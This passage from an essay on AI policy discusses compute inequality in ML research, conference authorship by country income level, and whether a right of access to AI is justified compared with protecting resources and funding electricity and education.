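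*Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a 2026 position paper, argues that unequal access also affects which questions researchers ask. It proposes conference tracks for work that needs little computing, mandatory comparisons with lightweight models, and standard reporting of computing and energy use. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that reviewers who expect large experiments by default make publication depend on a researcher's budget. It recommends that reviewers accept modest experiments that clearly isolate how a method works.

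These proposals could reduce energy use while letting more people take part, so they avoid the conflict that CARAML describes. Comparisons with lightweight models would also show when a large model is unnecessary. The main risk is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so somebody still needs enough computing power to check. Public research computers could provide it.

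The evidence that computing is the main barrier is mixed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which most academic researchers did not see computing as their main constraint, as well as studies that found a lack of computing limits their work on the most advanced models. Both findings can be true, because researchers may choose questions that fit their budgets and then feel little constraint.

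Bakhtiarifard and colleagues counted papers at major conferences by the income level of the authors' countries. They conclude that the distribution has become more skewed in recent years, but their data show two opposite trends. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, the share from high-income countries fell from 97% in 2006 to 70% in 2025. Upper-middle-income countries, probably mostly China, gained nearly all of that share. The share from lower-middle-income and low-income countries, where more than 40% of the world's people live, fell from 3% to 1%. These percentages exclude papers whose authors' countries were unknown, about a fifth of the total in 2025. A lack of computing probably contributes to the gap, as do weaker university funding, the cost of travel and the emigration of trained researchers.

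### Does access need a right?

A right that protects future generations has to last, but a parliament can usually repeal its predecessors' laws. Constitutions and treaties are harder to change, though a country can amend its constitution or withdraw from a treaty. Rights to services can still last for generations, as free schooling has, if voters keep supporting them.

Tying such a right closely to today's technology would be a mistake. A right to telegraph service, granted in 1900, would be useless now. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on the technology of their time. A law could therefore guarantee education or access to information and let each government decide whether AI is a good way to provide it.

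The two parts of the proposed right also affect later generations differently. A duty to provide AI services commits future taxpayers to paying for something they may not want, while a limit on environmental damage restricts people today and leaves later generations with more choices. Most AI models go out of use within a few years, so people in 2100 are unlikely to need today's chatbots, but they will need groundwater and a stable climate. The case for protecting resources is therefore much stronger, and it doesn't require a right to AI.

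Public money should arguably go to electricity and education before AI access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that two billion people lack internet access, and a right to AI would do little for them until they are connected. AI access competes with these needs more for money than for energy, since twenty text questions a day use less than 2 kWh a year, while lights, a phone and a fan for one person would take 100 kWh.

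Supporters of early access can point to mobile phones, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh credit with improving incomes, education and public health in poor countries where other reforms were slow. Governments don't have to wire every village before they offer AI to people who are already connected. But if a budget can't cover both AI and basic services, electricity and schooling should come first, because people need them to use AI well and for much else.

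The most practical objection to a right of access is that open models and cheaper hardware may provide access without one. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if the developer shuts down or raises its prices, provided they still have a suitable machine and power. Smaller models are also improving. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

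But open models don't give everyone the means to build AI. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that a few organisations still train most of them and could stop releasing new ones. The position paper on compute inequality argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits won't solve the problem on their own. Leading developers buy the cheaper hardware too, and in much larger quantities.

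For people who already have a device and a connection, open models and falling prices probably do more to secure basic services than a new right of access would. They do less for speakers of languages that current models handle badly, who may be too few or too poor to attract a company. A government could pay for training data in those languages and offer the resulting model through schools and libraries. It could do so without creating a right, but a right would let those speakers challenge a government that refused.
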